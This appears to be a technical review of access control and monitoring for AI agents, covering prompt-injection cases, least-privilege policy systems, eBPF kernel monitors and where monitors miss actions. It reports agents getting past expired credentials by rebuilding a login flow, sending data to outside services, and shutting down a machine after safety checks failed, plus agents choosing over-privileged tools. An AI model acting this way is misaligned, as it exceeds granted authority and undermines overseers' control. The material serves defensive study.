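Agents can start other agents. The manager's agent might start a sub-agent to summarise the meeting notes while it writes the rest of the report. The same rule applies, and the sub-agent's authority can't exceed the main agent's effective authority. The sub-agent needs to read the notes for a minute or two and doesn't need to publish anything.

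*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a chain that runs from the human user through the operator, the main agent and its sub-agents to the tool. In a well-designed system, authority can only shrink along this chain. OAuth's token exchange standard can record the chain by naming the sub-agent as the current actor and the main agent as an earlier one. This record helps investigators but doesn't limit anyone's rights. The server that issues the tokens has to limit them by granting each sub-agent fewer rights than the main agent has.

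In the status report example, a sub-agent that can't publish would read the supplier's email. But it sends its summary back to the main agent, which can publish, and the summary may repeat the supplier's instruction. Narrower credentials limit authority but don't track where text came from. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep separate records of who passed authority to whom and where each piece of text came from, and they argue that a decision about a tool call needs both.

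### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

In August 2026, Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal published the fullest public account of these ideas in use, describing a year of running Azure SRE Agent. The agent investigates and repairs faults in systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large computer systems running.) Their account gives no failure rates, so it is better evidence of what went wrong than of how well the repairs work.

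They describe four incidents, none involving an attacker. In an early test, the agent's short-lived token for GitHub, a site that stores program code, expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure from it and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens in its own files. The first token had expired on schedule, but this didn't end the agent's access because the agent could reach the code that obtained tokens.

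In another incident, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it sent the picture to a free online text-recognition service. This was a test image, but the agent could have sent a customer's data the same way.

Microsoft responded to both by moving the controls out of the agent's reach. The harness now runs in a trusted environment, while code written by the model runs in a separate small virtual machine for each agent. Outgoing connections are blocked unless a rule allows them. Programs in the virtual machine still request credentials in the usual way, but they receive a handle, a string that grants no access by itself. A proxy outside the virtual machine replaces the handle with a real credential only if the request matches the tool call, destination and operation for which Microsoft's system issued the handle. Each handle works only once, and one issued for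 a particular code repository won't give access to another, even on the same site.

This approach applies the administrator's brokered session to single tool calls. It concentrates risk in the proxy and the service that supplies its credentials, because anyone who controlled them could use every right the agents have. Both belong to the trusted computing base and need at least as much protection as a password vault.

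The proxy wouldn't have prevented the third incident. The agent came across a customer's credential in a code repository, as ordinary text in a file it was allowed to read. It repeated the credential in its investigation report and stored it in its memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model sees them, but it can only remove secrets it recognises.

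In the last incident, the agent had orders to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it matched the situation to an earlier case in its memory and shut the machine down anyway. It used a valid credential for an operation it had permission to perform.

Mehta and Agarwal write that, for now, the agent can read freely, needs a person's approval to change anything, and can't delete. They consider this safe but too blunt, and are building a separate check that weighs the risk of each action. Microsoft's documentation for the product describes an Autonomous mode as well as one where a person approves the agent's proposals, so the approval rule may not apply to every customer.

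The agent also serves whole teams, which raises the question of whose authority it uses. Mehta and Agarwal's rule is that the system may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it. A person's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available before the model starts work. If the agent lacks a permission, an SRE Agent administrator can lend it her own for that action, and she is recorded in the result as the person who authorised it. For that action, the agent can exceed its own rights but not hers, since, according to Microsoft's instructions, the action still fails if she lacks the necessary rights herself.

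Mehta and Agarwal also report gaps that they found and closed. One was that an action blocked in one tool was still possible through another route, the same kind of fault that Li and colleagues found in coding agents. Another was that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, could not detect when a connected tool server added new abilities after Microsoft had approved it.

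### Misuse of a valid credential

Human administrators give a reason when they ask for access, and a colleague can question them about it. An agent can also give a reason, but the model generates it from input that may include the supplier's email. If the email persuades the agent that clients need the inventory, the agent will probably give a sensible-sounding reason for opening it, and may repeat that reason if questioned. Silverlock accepts inferred intent as one signal of risk but notes that an attacker can shape it through the same input. A decision is safer when it depends on facts the agent can't write, such as who started the task and which template she chose.

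An agent can misuse access even when the decision to grant it was correct. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pays invoices and notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, but renewing means signing a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A credential limited only by payee and amount would not block this. OpenAI recommends requiring separate approval for new commitments, and the payment system must be able to detect them for this to work.

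Short expiry times protect against credentials that someone steals or forgets to withdraw, but they do little to stop an agent from misusing its access, since it can do so within seconds. Limits on the number of uses help more. For example, a permission to publish once would stop the manager's agent from posting a second page, though not from posting a bad first one.

Silverlock's example shows that a design can go much further when the output is simple. A finance agent fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to an internal channel. One ledger entry contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case at the processor. The attempt fails because the system withdrew the agent's permission to open support cases before letting it see the protected payment report. The agent can't put the history in its summary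 either, because the summary has fixed fields for a status and some totals, with no space for free text, and a trusted program posts it to a fixed address.

A status report for clients can't work like that, because most of it is free text. The firm could fix the destination and reject attachments. It could also stop the agent from publishing once it has read anything confidential. But the agent has to read the meeting notes to do its job, and if the notes contain a confidential remark, that rule blocks the report. Silverlock acknowledges that such broad restrictions will block harmless work, and that his design can't prevent leaks through an approved destination or an output format that allows too much.

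An agent can also reach an improper result through a series of proper requests. For example, ten prices from ten permitted documents may together reveal what the firm keeps in its confidential inventory, even if the agent never opened the inventory file. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such accumulation as one of the main gaps in current systems, along with enforcement while the agent runs.

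### When the user already has too much access

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suffered an outage while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to a February 2026 *Financial Times* report, summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the outage lasted 13 hours, the AI tools had the permissions of a human operator, and AWS did not require a second person to review their changes.

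In a rebuttal, Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the event. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

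Even if that is true, the incident is relevant to agents. On Amazon's own account, the engineer had more access than anyone intended, and a tool that runs with its user's rights inherits that mistake. The engineer might have held the role for years without deleting anything, but an agent working to finish a job may try actions that its user would not. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. This adds a check by a second person but doesn't narrow an overly broad role. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't explain who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

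The intersection rule offers some protection when a user's rights are too broad, as long as the other two columns don't copy the first. A separate role for the tool, without the right to delete live systems, would have blocked such an action even for an engineer who could do it herself. If the firm gives the agent every right its user has, only the task list restricts it.

Firms can also look for excess permissions in the records. Silverlock proposes comparing each template with the permissions its runs used, and asking its owner to remove those that many successful runs never needed. He warns that an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. Repeated refusals are an even weaker reason to add a permission, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Changes therefore need human approval and apply only to later runs. This process narrows the agent's templates,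 but the firm still has to review what its employees can access.

### One agent serving several people

The intersection rule assumes one user per task. Suppose the manager shares her agent with a colleague who isn't allowed to see the inventory. She asks the agent how much equipment the firm has, and later he asks the same question. If the agent repeats its earlier answer, he gets figures from a file he can't open, even though every file access was permitted when it happened.

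Running the agent separately for each person would protect the figures, but it would lose the shared memory that makes a team agent useful. Limiting the agent to what both people may see would also protect them, but the manager couldn't ask about her own inventory. Silverlock would prefer to label every retrieved item and stored answer with the authority under which the agent got it, then compare that label with the rights of whoever asks next. He says the complete system can't be built today. Microsoft limits each caller's tools and memory, which addresses part of the problem, but Mehta and Agarwal don't describe a way to track information once the model has rewritten it.

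### What NIST has published

NIST is working on guidance for agents' identities and access rights, but so far it has mostly asked questions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February draft, proposes a project to demonstrate existing standards with commercial products. Its questions include how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need, and how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined from several sources. The project would begin with agents inside organisations and exclude those from untrusted outsiders.

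The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk that November. By then, NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, but no finished practice guide. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to write in place of "AI".) Respondents to a separate NIST inquiry into agent security widely agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

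More detailed requirements may come from NIST overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists one for single agents and another for groups of agents. In October 2026, the only overlay with a detailed outline on that page was for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications from data.

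## How can permissions be matched to a task stated in ordinary language?

The firm can write a template for the weekly status report because the job repeats. Most requests to agents are less regular. The user types a sentence and the agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody has a list of the actions the job needs. A policy engine needs such a list to enforce least privilege, so someone or something has to produce it from the user's sentence.

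### One sentence, several possible policies

The manager's request, "Publish this week's status report from the project folder", names a folder and implies a web page. It doesn't say which files the report needs, and she may not remember their names herself. Someone who knew them could write this policy:

```
allow list_folder   when path == "project"
allow read_file     when path in ["project/notes-mon",
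                                  "project/notes-thu",
                                  "project/tasks"]
allow publish_page  when page == "clients/status"
                     and attachments.length == 0
```

Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. The system blocks any call that no rule allows, so the inventory needs no rule of its own.

A `read_file` rule that listed only Monday's notes would be too narrow. The agent couldn't open Thursday's notes or the task list, and it might publish a report that leaves out half the week. A rule that allowed `read_file` on every path beginning with "project" would be too broad because it would cover the inventory, even though it is the most literal reading of what the manager typed.

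The right policy also changes when the user asks for something else. Christodorescu and colleagues say one safe response is to wipe the agent's context and work out a new policy from scratch, but the agent then loses everything it has learned. They would prefer policy languages precise enough for a program to work out how a new rule changes the agent's overall authority. Rules also have to apply to actions whose effects are clear. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, but a rule about clicks means very little, so a system called ceLLMate applies its rules to the web requests that the clicks produce.

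### How Progent writes and changes a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules like these for each task. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the current rules without involving a model. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it. After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message that explains the refusal. It normally returns the message so that the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

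In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The starting policy allows only a search for that email. After reading it, the agent finds that it must summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The policy model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post its summary.

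Progent treats these updates differently depending on whether they add permissions. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows. An SMT solver, a program that can check whether a logical statement holds for every possible value, tests this for each tool. Limiting Slack posts to one name passes the test. Adding the mail and Slack tools fails it, so that update needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

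A firm can also add fixed rules that apply to every task. If a fixed rule forbids a call, no task policy can allow it.

### How well Progent worked

For the May 2026 version of the study, Shi and colleagues used two public benchmarks of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB has ten other scenarios. Both include hostile instructions in the data that tools return. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy model. In the main tests, Progent automatically approved every proposed widening of permissions, to imitate a careless user.

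| Benchmark | Policy | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | Starting policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Updated, every widening approved | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Updated, a person reviews the starting policy and every widening | 0% |
| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| ASB | Updated, every widening approved | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues give task-success rates only in charts. They say that success was maintained on both benchmarks, with at most a marginal drop for some agent models when there was no attack. Only 6 per cent of policy updates on AgentDojo widened the policy, so a human reviewer would have had few decisions to make. The zero in the table assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never approve a policy that leaves the payment recipient unrestricted.

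The starting policy alone stopped most of the attacks, which suggests that most of them needed a tool call that the user's task didn't require. Progent is strongest in such cases. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because a policy that permits booking hotels can't stop them. They also set fixed rules on AgentDojo that allowed common, non-sensitive read-only tools for every task. The AgentDojo results are therefore mainly about actions such as sending and paying, and give little evidence of whether a model can pick out the three files the manager's agent should read.

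### When the policy model has read hostile text

Progent's starting policy is fairly safe from injection because the policy model sees only the user's request and the list of tools. Updates are riskier because they depend on what the tools return. The model first decides whether an update might be needed, and only then reads the tool's result and drafts new rules.

Shi and colleagues tested this with hostile text aimed at the policy model, including text that told it to permit the attacker's tools. The attack success rate rose only slightly. But Progent was again approving every widening of permissions, so the solver's check blocked nothing, and the result depended on GPT-4o mostly not following the text. Refusing to widen permissions gives firmer protection because it works even if the hostile text completely controls the policy model.

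That protection covers only permissions the agent doesn't yet have. If the manager's starting policy allows the whole project folder, the supplier's email can lead the agent to the inventory without a policy update. An update that narrows permissions can also be wrong. If hostile text supplied a false Slack name, the policy model might limit posts to the wrong person, and the solver would accept the update because it adds no permission. The recipient's name should therefore come from a source that outsiders can't write to, such as the firm's staff directory.

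The list of tools can be a weak point too. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have identified the attack tools without knowing which tools to trust.

When a user makes a second request in the same session, the agent's context may already contain hostile text, which is the problem Christodorescu and colleagues describe. The system could give the policy model only the user's new words, but then a request like "Do the same for the other project" would be hard to turn into rules, because its meaning depends on the earlier conversation.

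### Who should write the rules?

Administrators can write permission rules by hand. They know which data is confidential, and colleagues can review the rules before anyone relies on them. On ASB, hand-written rules cut attack success to zero, but the people who wrote them had extra knowledge of the scenarios. In practice, administrators have to write rules before they know the task.

Users know what they want but rarely know which files and tool arguments it involves. A model can fill in those details within seconds for any task, but it may take "from the project folder" literally. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user's request can also conflict with the organisation's rules. Neither the user nor the model can therefore safely write the policy alone.

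Dividing the work makes sense. The firm's administrator could forbid agents to read the inventory when they prepare anything for clients. A model could then draft the rules for the status report, and the manager could check them before the agent starts. She is unlikely to read a long policy, but she can check three file names and one web page. Progent supports this arrangement through fixed rules and an optional review of the starting policy.

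### AgenticOS and permission by purpose

Progent adds a check to existing agents, whereas *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes rebuilding the operating system. Instead of giving agents general powers to open files, make connections and start programs, the system would base permissions on the purpose of a task, so that what it grants matches what the user authorises.

In AgenticOS, an agent would have to submit a Manifest before it starts, a structured declaration of which documents it will read, where it will write, which websites and tools it needs, and when a person must confirm an action. A component called Weaver would then build an environment containing only the specific functions declared, such as `ReadDeclaredDoc` and `SendMessage`. The environment would have no general function for opening files or starting programs, and an agent whose Manifest doesn't mention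 the network would have no network functions.

A trusted layer called the Logic Shutter would compare each request with the Manifest and label data by its source. A separate gateway would hold the credentials and carry out approved actions, and a very small kernel would keep agents apart. For the status report, the Manifest would list the notes and task list as inputs and the clients' page as the output. It could also forbid any flow of data from the inventory to that page, a combination an ordinary kernel doesn't check.

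Zhao and colleagues call AgenticOS a conceptual architecture and report no implementation or measurements. They accept that existing software wouldn't run in it unmodified and that the extra checks would slow agents down.

Zhao and colleagues also leave open how a user's sentence becomes a Manifest. The agent submits the Manifest, but their security analysis assumes Manifests come from a trusted source, so someone would have to check what the agent wrote. They do discuss intent drift, in which an agent declares one purpose and pursues another. Because no program can determine the purpose of arbitrary code, they rely on restricted programming languages, monitoring and human confirmation. If the Manifest is too broad, an agent can pursue a very different purpose using only declared functions.

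### Agents that choose more power than they need

Even a well-written policy may allow several ways to do the same job. An agent asked about tomorrow's meetings might have one tool that reads the calendar and another that searches the user's calendar, email and files. Both can answer the question, but a mistake or an injection can do more harm through the broader tool.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents make the riskier choice. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios, each with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task. The researchers made the lower-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, to see whether the agent would try again or turn to a more powerful tool. The agent had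 five turns and failed if it used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. These rates include the effect of the deliberate tool errors, which raised them considerably. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool on its first call in only 5 scenarios, but did so after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. Tools fail in practice, so the test is reasonable, but the rates don't describe tasks without tool errors.

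Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed at privilege worked better, though Qwen3-8B still made over-privileged choices in 27 per cent of scenarios.

### Elastic least privilege

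*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites the six-of-11 result as evidence that agents need to see how much authority each option uses, but doesn't mention the deliberate errors. It proposes putting a price on that authority. The idea dates back at least to 2004, when JASON, a group that advises the US government, proposed charging intelligence staff risk tokens for access to documents.

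Under the proposal, an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. Each loan expires after a set time and draws on a budget that refills gradually. The planner, which chooses the agent's next action, receives the amount of budget each option would use and can return a permission early to save budget. A separate component issues the credentials and enforces the limits even if the planner does not factor in these amounts.

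The cost per minute is

cost = s × Σ(h × w)

where the sum covers every borrowed permission. The weight w reflects what the permission can change, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out. With one of these three present, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third whatever the budget. It also keeps counting sensitive data after the agent gives up access, because the data may still be in its context.

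In the status report task, the supplier's email counts as untrusted input, and the clients' page counts as a way to send information out. The system would therefore refuse to open the inventory. It would also block the report if the firm had labelled the meeting notes as sensitive.

Parkinson and his co-authors illustrate the prices with a coding agent repairing a program. If it requests 20 minutes of read and write access at the start, it uses 240 units. If it reads first, then borrows write access for six minutes and returns it, it uses 93. They chose these settings to show how the model behaves, and have not built a prototype or tested the model with real agents. In their simulated attack, the ban on the forbidden combination prevented the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could hold.

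### Do agents respond to the price?

The proposal depends on planners taking the prices into account. Later that October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool with its type of access and a fixed cost from 1 to 10. The agents had no budget, and nothing enforced the labels. In some runs, the researchers also told the agents to follow least privilege and to retry failed tools before using more powerful ones.

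In the table, "too early" means using a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones, which is the failure Yang and colleagues counted. "Safely completed" means finishing the task without using any higher-privilege tool.

| Model | Too early, no labels | Too early, labels | Too early, labels and instruction | Safely completed, no labels | Safely completed, labels and instruction |
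|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
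| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

On most models, labels alone mainly delayed the unnecessary use of powerful tools. An agent would try each lower-privilege tool once, get three errors and then use a powerful tool, although retrying any of the lower-privilege tools would have worked. The original measure doesn't count this as a failure, so it can badly understate how often agents use more power than they need. Without labels, Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18 per cent of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3 per cent.

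Adding the instruction led more agents to retry, and safe completion rose for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which often responded to errors by calling tools that didn't exist. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone worked better than the combination. Claude's completion rates were low for a different reason than the other models'. It usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished.

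The content of the labels mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with response times in the same format, no model improved significantly and two got worse. But agents read these labels as part of their input, so an attacker who can edit a tool's description could make a powerful tool look less powerful. The labels have to come from a source that the agent's input can't alter. Even accurate labels leave the choice to the model, so when a narrower tool can do the job, it is safer to leave the more powerful one out of the policy.

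## Where must a monitor sit to see what an agent does?

Even if the manager's firm writes its policy for status reports carefully, the policy can't stop an upload that bypasses the policy engine. A monitor's position determines which actions reach it and how much information comes with each one. The position that catches the most actions also provides the least information about them.

### One upload, three positions

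The agent might upload the inventory spreadsheet to the clients' page with the firm's publishing tool, which runs on a tool server (a separate program that offers tools to agents). Or it might run an upload program from the shell.

The firm could put its monitor in a gateway, a relay between the harness and the tool servers. If the agent uses the publishing tool, the gateway receives the tool's name, the address of the page and the attached file, and it can refuse the attachment. But it may not receive the manager's request. A gateway gets the user's request only if another component passes it on, as Errico (2026) points out in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for systems that check agents' actions before they run. The shell program is a bigger problem, because it connects to the website directly and the gateway receives nothing. A network rule that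 blocks all outgoing connections except those through the gateway would fix this.

A monitor inside the harness runs just before the harness carries out a tool call. It has access to the whole conversation, including the manager's request and the supplier's email, so it is best placed to detect that a status report doesn't need the inventory. But it covers only the calls that pass through it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) notes that a check developers wrap around each tool misses any tool they forget to wrap.

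When the agent uses the shell, the harness has the text of the command but no record of what the program then does. *Kairos* (2026) makes the general point that monitors at this level observe only the actions an agent declares. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, tested this with a tool that checks a software patch, as described, but also deletes a system file. The call and its output both look normal, so a monitor that reads only those cannot detect the deletion.

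The kernel handles both uploads, because both require a process to open the spreadsheet and make a connection. Its records include the file's path, the process that opened it, and a numerical network address with a port number. They normally don't include what was uploaded, because the sending program has already encrypted it. Joos and Pradel point out that installing a software package therefore looks the same in these records as sending data to an attacker's server, since both use the usual port for web traffic.

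| Position | Upload through the publishing tool | Upload by a program run from the shell | Has the manager's request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Tool name, page, attached file | Nothing | Only if another component passes it on |
| Harness | Tool name, arguments, conversation so far | Text of the command | Yes |
| Kernel | File path, process, network address | File path, process, network address | No |

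### How eBPF puts a monitor in the kernel

Most kernel monitors for agents use eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which lets an administrator add small programs to a running Linux kernel without changing the kernel's code. An eBPF program attaches to a hook, a point in the kernel such as where a process starts or a file opens, and runs each time the kernel reaches that point.

The kernel loads an eBPF program only after a component called the verifier has analysed it and established that it will finish and use memory safely (Cui, Gu and colleagues, *Agent-Warden*, 2026). The verifier also limits a program's size, which *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) puts at one million instructions. An eBPF program can keep data between events in tables called maps, and it can send records to an ordinary program outside the kernel. Monitors usually use short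 eBPF programs to select and record events, and a larger program outside the kernel to interpret them.

The verifier protects the kernel from a faulty monitor, but it doesn't check whether the monitor's rules make sense. Loading eBPF programs requires special privileges, so this protection depends on the agent not having administrator rights. Cui and colleagues also assume that the kernel is sound.

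A monitor could avoid eBPF by listing the running processes at regular intervals, which works on any operating system but can miss processes that start and end between checks. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) tested this with processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. Their monitor found 18 out of 30 when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and none when it checked every half second. A hook avoids these gaps because it runs on every event. Their monitor also lengthened three test workloads by between 62 and 409 per cent, though the highest figure is for a job that normally took under a tenth of a second, so starting the monitor probably accounts for much of it.

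### How AgentSight connects a model's output to its effects

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to collect two streams of records. One comes from the encryption library that the harness uses, where AgentSight copies messages to the model before encryption and replies after decryption. The other comes from the kernel and covers the programs that start, the files they open and the connections they make. AgentSight keeps only events from the agent's own process and its descendants.

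It then uses three clues to match system events to the model's replies:

- Process lineage: the event comes from a process that the agent started, directly or through other processes.
- Timing: the event follows a reply from the model within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Arguments: a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

If the model requests the inventory file and a program started by the harness opens it a tenth of a second later, all three clues match. A second AI model then evaluates whether the events in the combined record fit the task.

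In one test, a coding agent followed a link to a web page containing hidden instructions to send out a system file. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. This shows that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it misses attacks or flags harmless work.

They measured the overhead on three tasks with Claude Code, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4 per cent to the time for studying a code repository, 4.9 per cent for writing code and 0.4 per cent for compiling a project, an average of 2.9 per cent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later reported 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7 per cent on similar tasks, with five runs each. The overhead is evidently small, but neither study had enough runs to settle the exact figure. Bao and colleagues note that on longer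 tasks, changes in network delay and in the number of model calls affect the running time far more than the monitor does.

The links are less certain than the events they connect. Wong and Chen point out that a harness record of a command doesn't prove that the command ran, and a kernel record of a process doesn't identify the tool call behind it. Their system links a command to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits, and it marks the link as an inference. But when Wong and Chen removed the right process from the records and left a similar one, the system could link the command to the wrong process, which could lead an investigator to blame the wrong agent.

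### Following an agent's work through files

Neither lineage nor timing can link an action to the agent when one program leaves a file for another. Suppose the agent saves its draft in a folder and the firm's website software publishes it overnight. The agent didn't start that software, and the publication comes hours after the model's last reply. Bao and colleagues explain that AgentSight would be unable to trace the action back to the agent in such a case.

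Agent-Warden is a monitor built for this problem. It marks the agent's process at the start and then applies four rules:

- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, the process that started it becomes marked too.

The website software would therefore become marked when it read the draft. Renaming the draft wouldn't hide its origin, because the mark belongs to the file, not its name. The last rule tracks helper programs that run only briefly, but it can mark a parent process that never used the helper's output.

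To test the rules, Cui and colleagues had an agent's script write a file, which another command renamed and an unrelated program later read. Langfuse, which records what an application reports about its own model and tool calls, could not trace the file after it left the application. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of its two methods of storing marks and two types of processor. Every run repeated the same scripted scenario, so the results give little indication of how many false links would build up on a busy office computer. In a separate stress test, Agent-Warden added between 0.2 and 3.5 per cent to the running time.

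Agent-Warden doesn't yet follow network connections or data that programs exchange without an ordinary file. It also doesn't record prompts, and its marks can disappear when the computer restarts or runs short of memory. It could show that the agent read the inventory before writing the draft, but not whether any stock figures ended up in the text.

AgentLoupe links activity on the system to the model by labelling each exchange with the model and attaching that label to the processes, files and connections that follow from it. In two case studies, Bao and colleagues traced a delayed action back to the exchange that caused it, and an instruction saved in one session to its effect in another. AgentLoupe added between 4.5 and 8 per cent to running times. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it labels activity that an exchange didn't cause, or misses activity that it did.

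### Fifteen routes and eight placements

None of these tests shows what share of an agent's actions a monitor checks. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) set out to measure that share in *guardscope*. They listed 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect, such as calls to remote tool servers, programs started from the shell and work handed to another agent. They drew the list from real harnesses and had AI models propose and review candidates, so it may not be complete.

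They also defined eight placements for a control, including no control, and worked out what each would do on every route. A control checks a route if the route passes through it. Sometimes a mechanism outside the policy, such as a network rule, blocks the route instead. In other cases, the result depends on the system's configuration.

| Placement | Routes checked | Routes blocked by a network rule | Depends on the setup |
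|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same, with other network traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with other traffic blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Permission checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

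Every monitor placed below the kernel misses five routes: file and network operations that the harness's process performs directly, traffic through a helper service on the same machine, jobs handed to a scheduler, background programs that outlast the tool call that started them, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. A kernel monitor covers four of these unconditionally, but it catches a scheduled job only if the job's eventual actions pass through one of its hooks. The only activity it can't check at all is that of a tool working entirely in the harness's memory, because such a tool doesn't call the kernel.

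Most products don't sit where coverage is widest. Among the systems Toyoda and colleagues classified, gateways were the largest group and kernel-level controls were rare.

### Why 13 routes became seven actions

Toyoda and colleagues then ran real controls in each placement. A program replayed the same 15 actions every time, with no language model involved. Before each run, it confirmed that the control could refuse a forbidden action. A separate eBPF sensor, Tracee, recorded what happened in the kernel, and the researchers compared its records with the control's log so that a control couldn't get credit for blocking an action that had gone ahead.

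The kernel placement used ActPlane, which enforces rules through eBPF hooks. It allowed six of the 15 actions, stopped one and did not check the other eight.

The 13 are routes in an analysis, while the seven are actions from a test of 15, all of which belonged to four routes. More importantly, the analysis describes what a kernel monitor could check if it had every hook it needed, but a real one checks only the events its developers have hooked. The unchecked actions in the test included all seven tool calls, which none of ActPlane's deployed hooks covered, and one direct network action that fell into a documented gap.

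Those gaps are specific to ActPlane, and more hooks might close them, but someone has to write and maintain those hooks. ActPlane failed to load on two other kernel versions that the researchers tried. A firm that buys a kernel-level product therefore needs to know which events the product hooks on the firm's machines.

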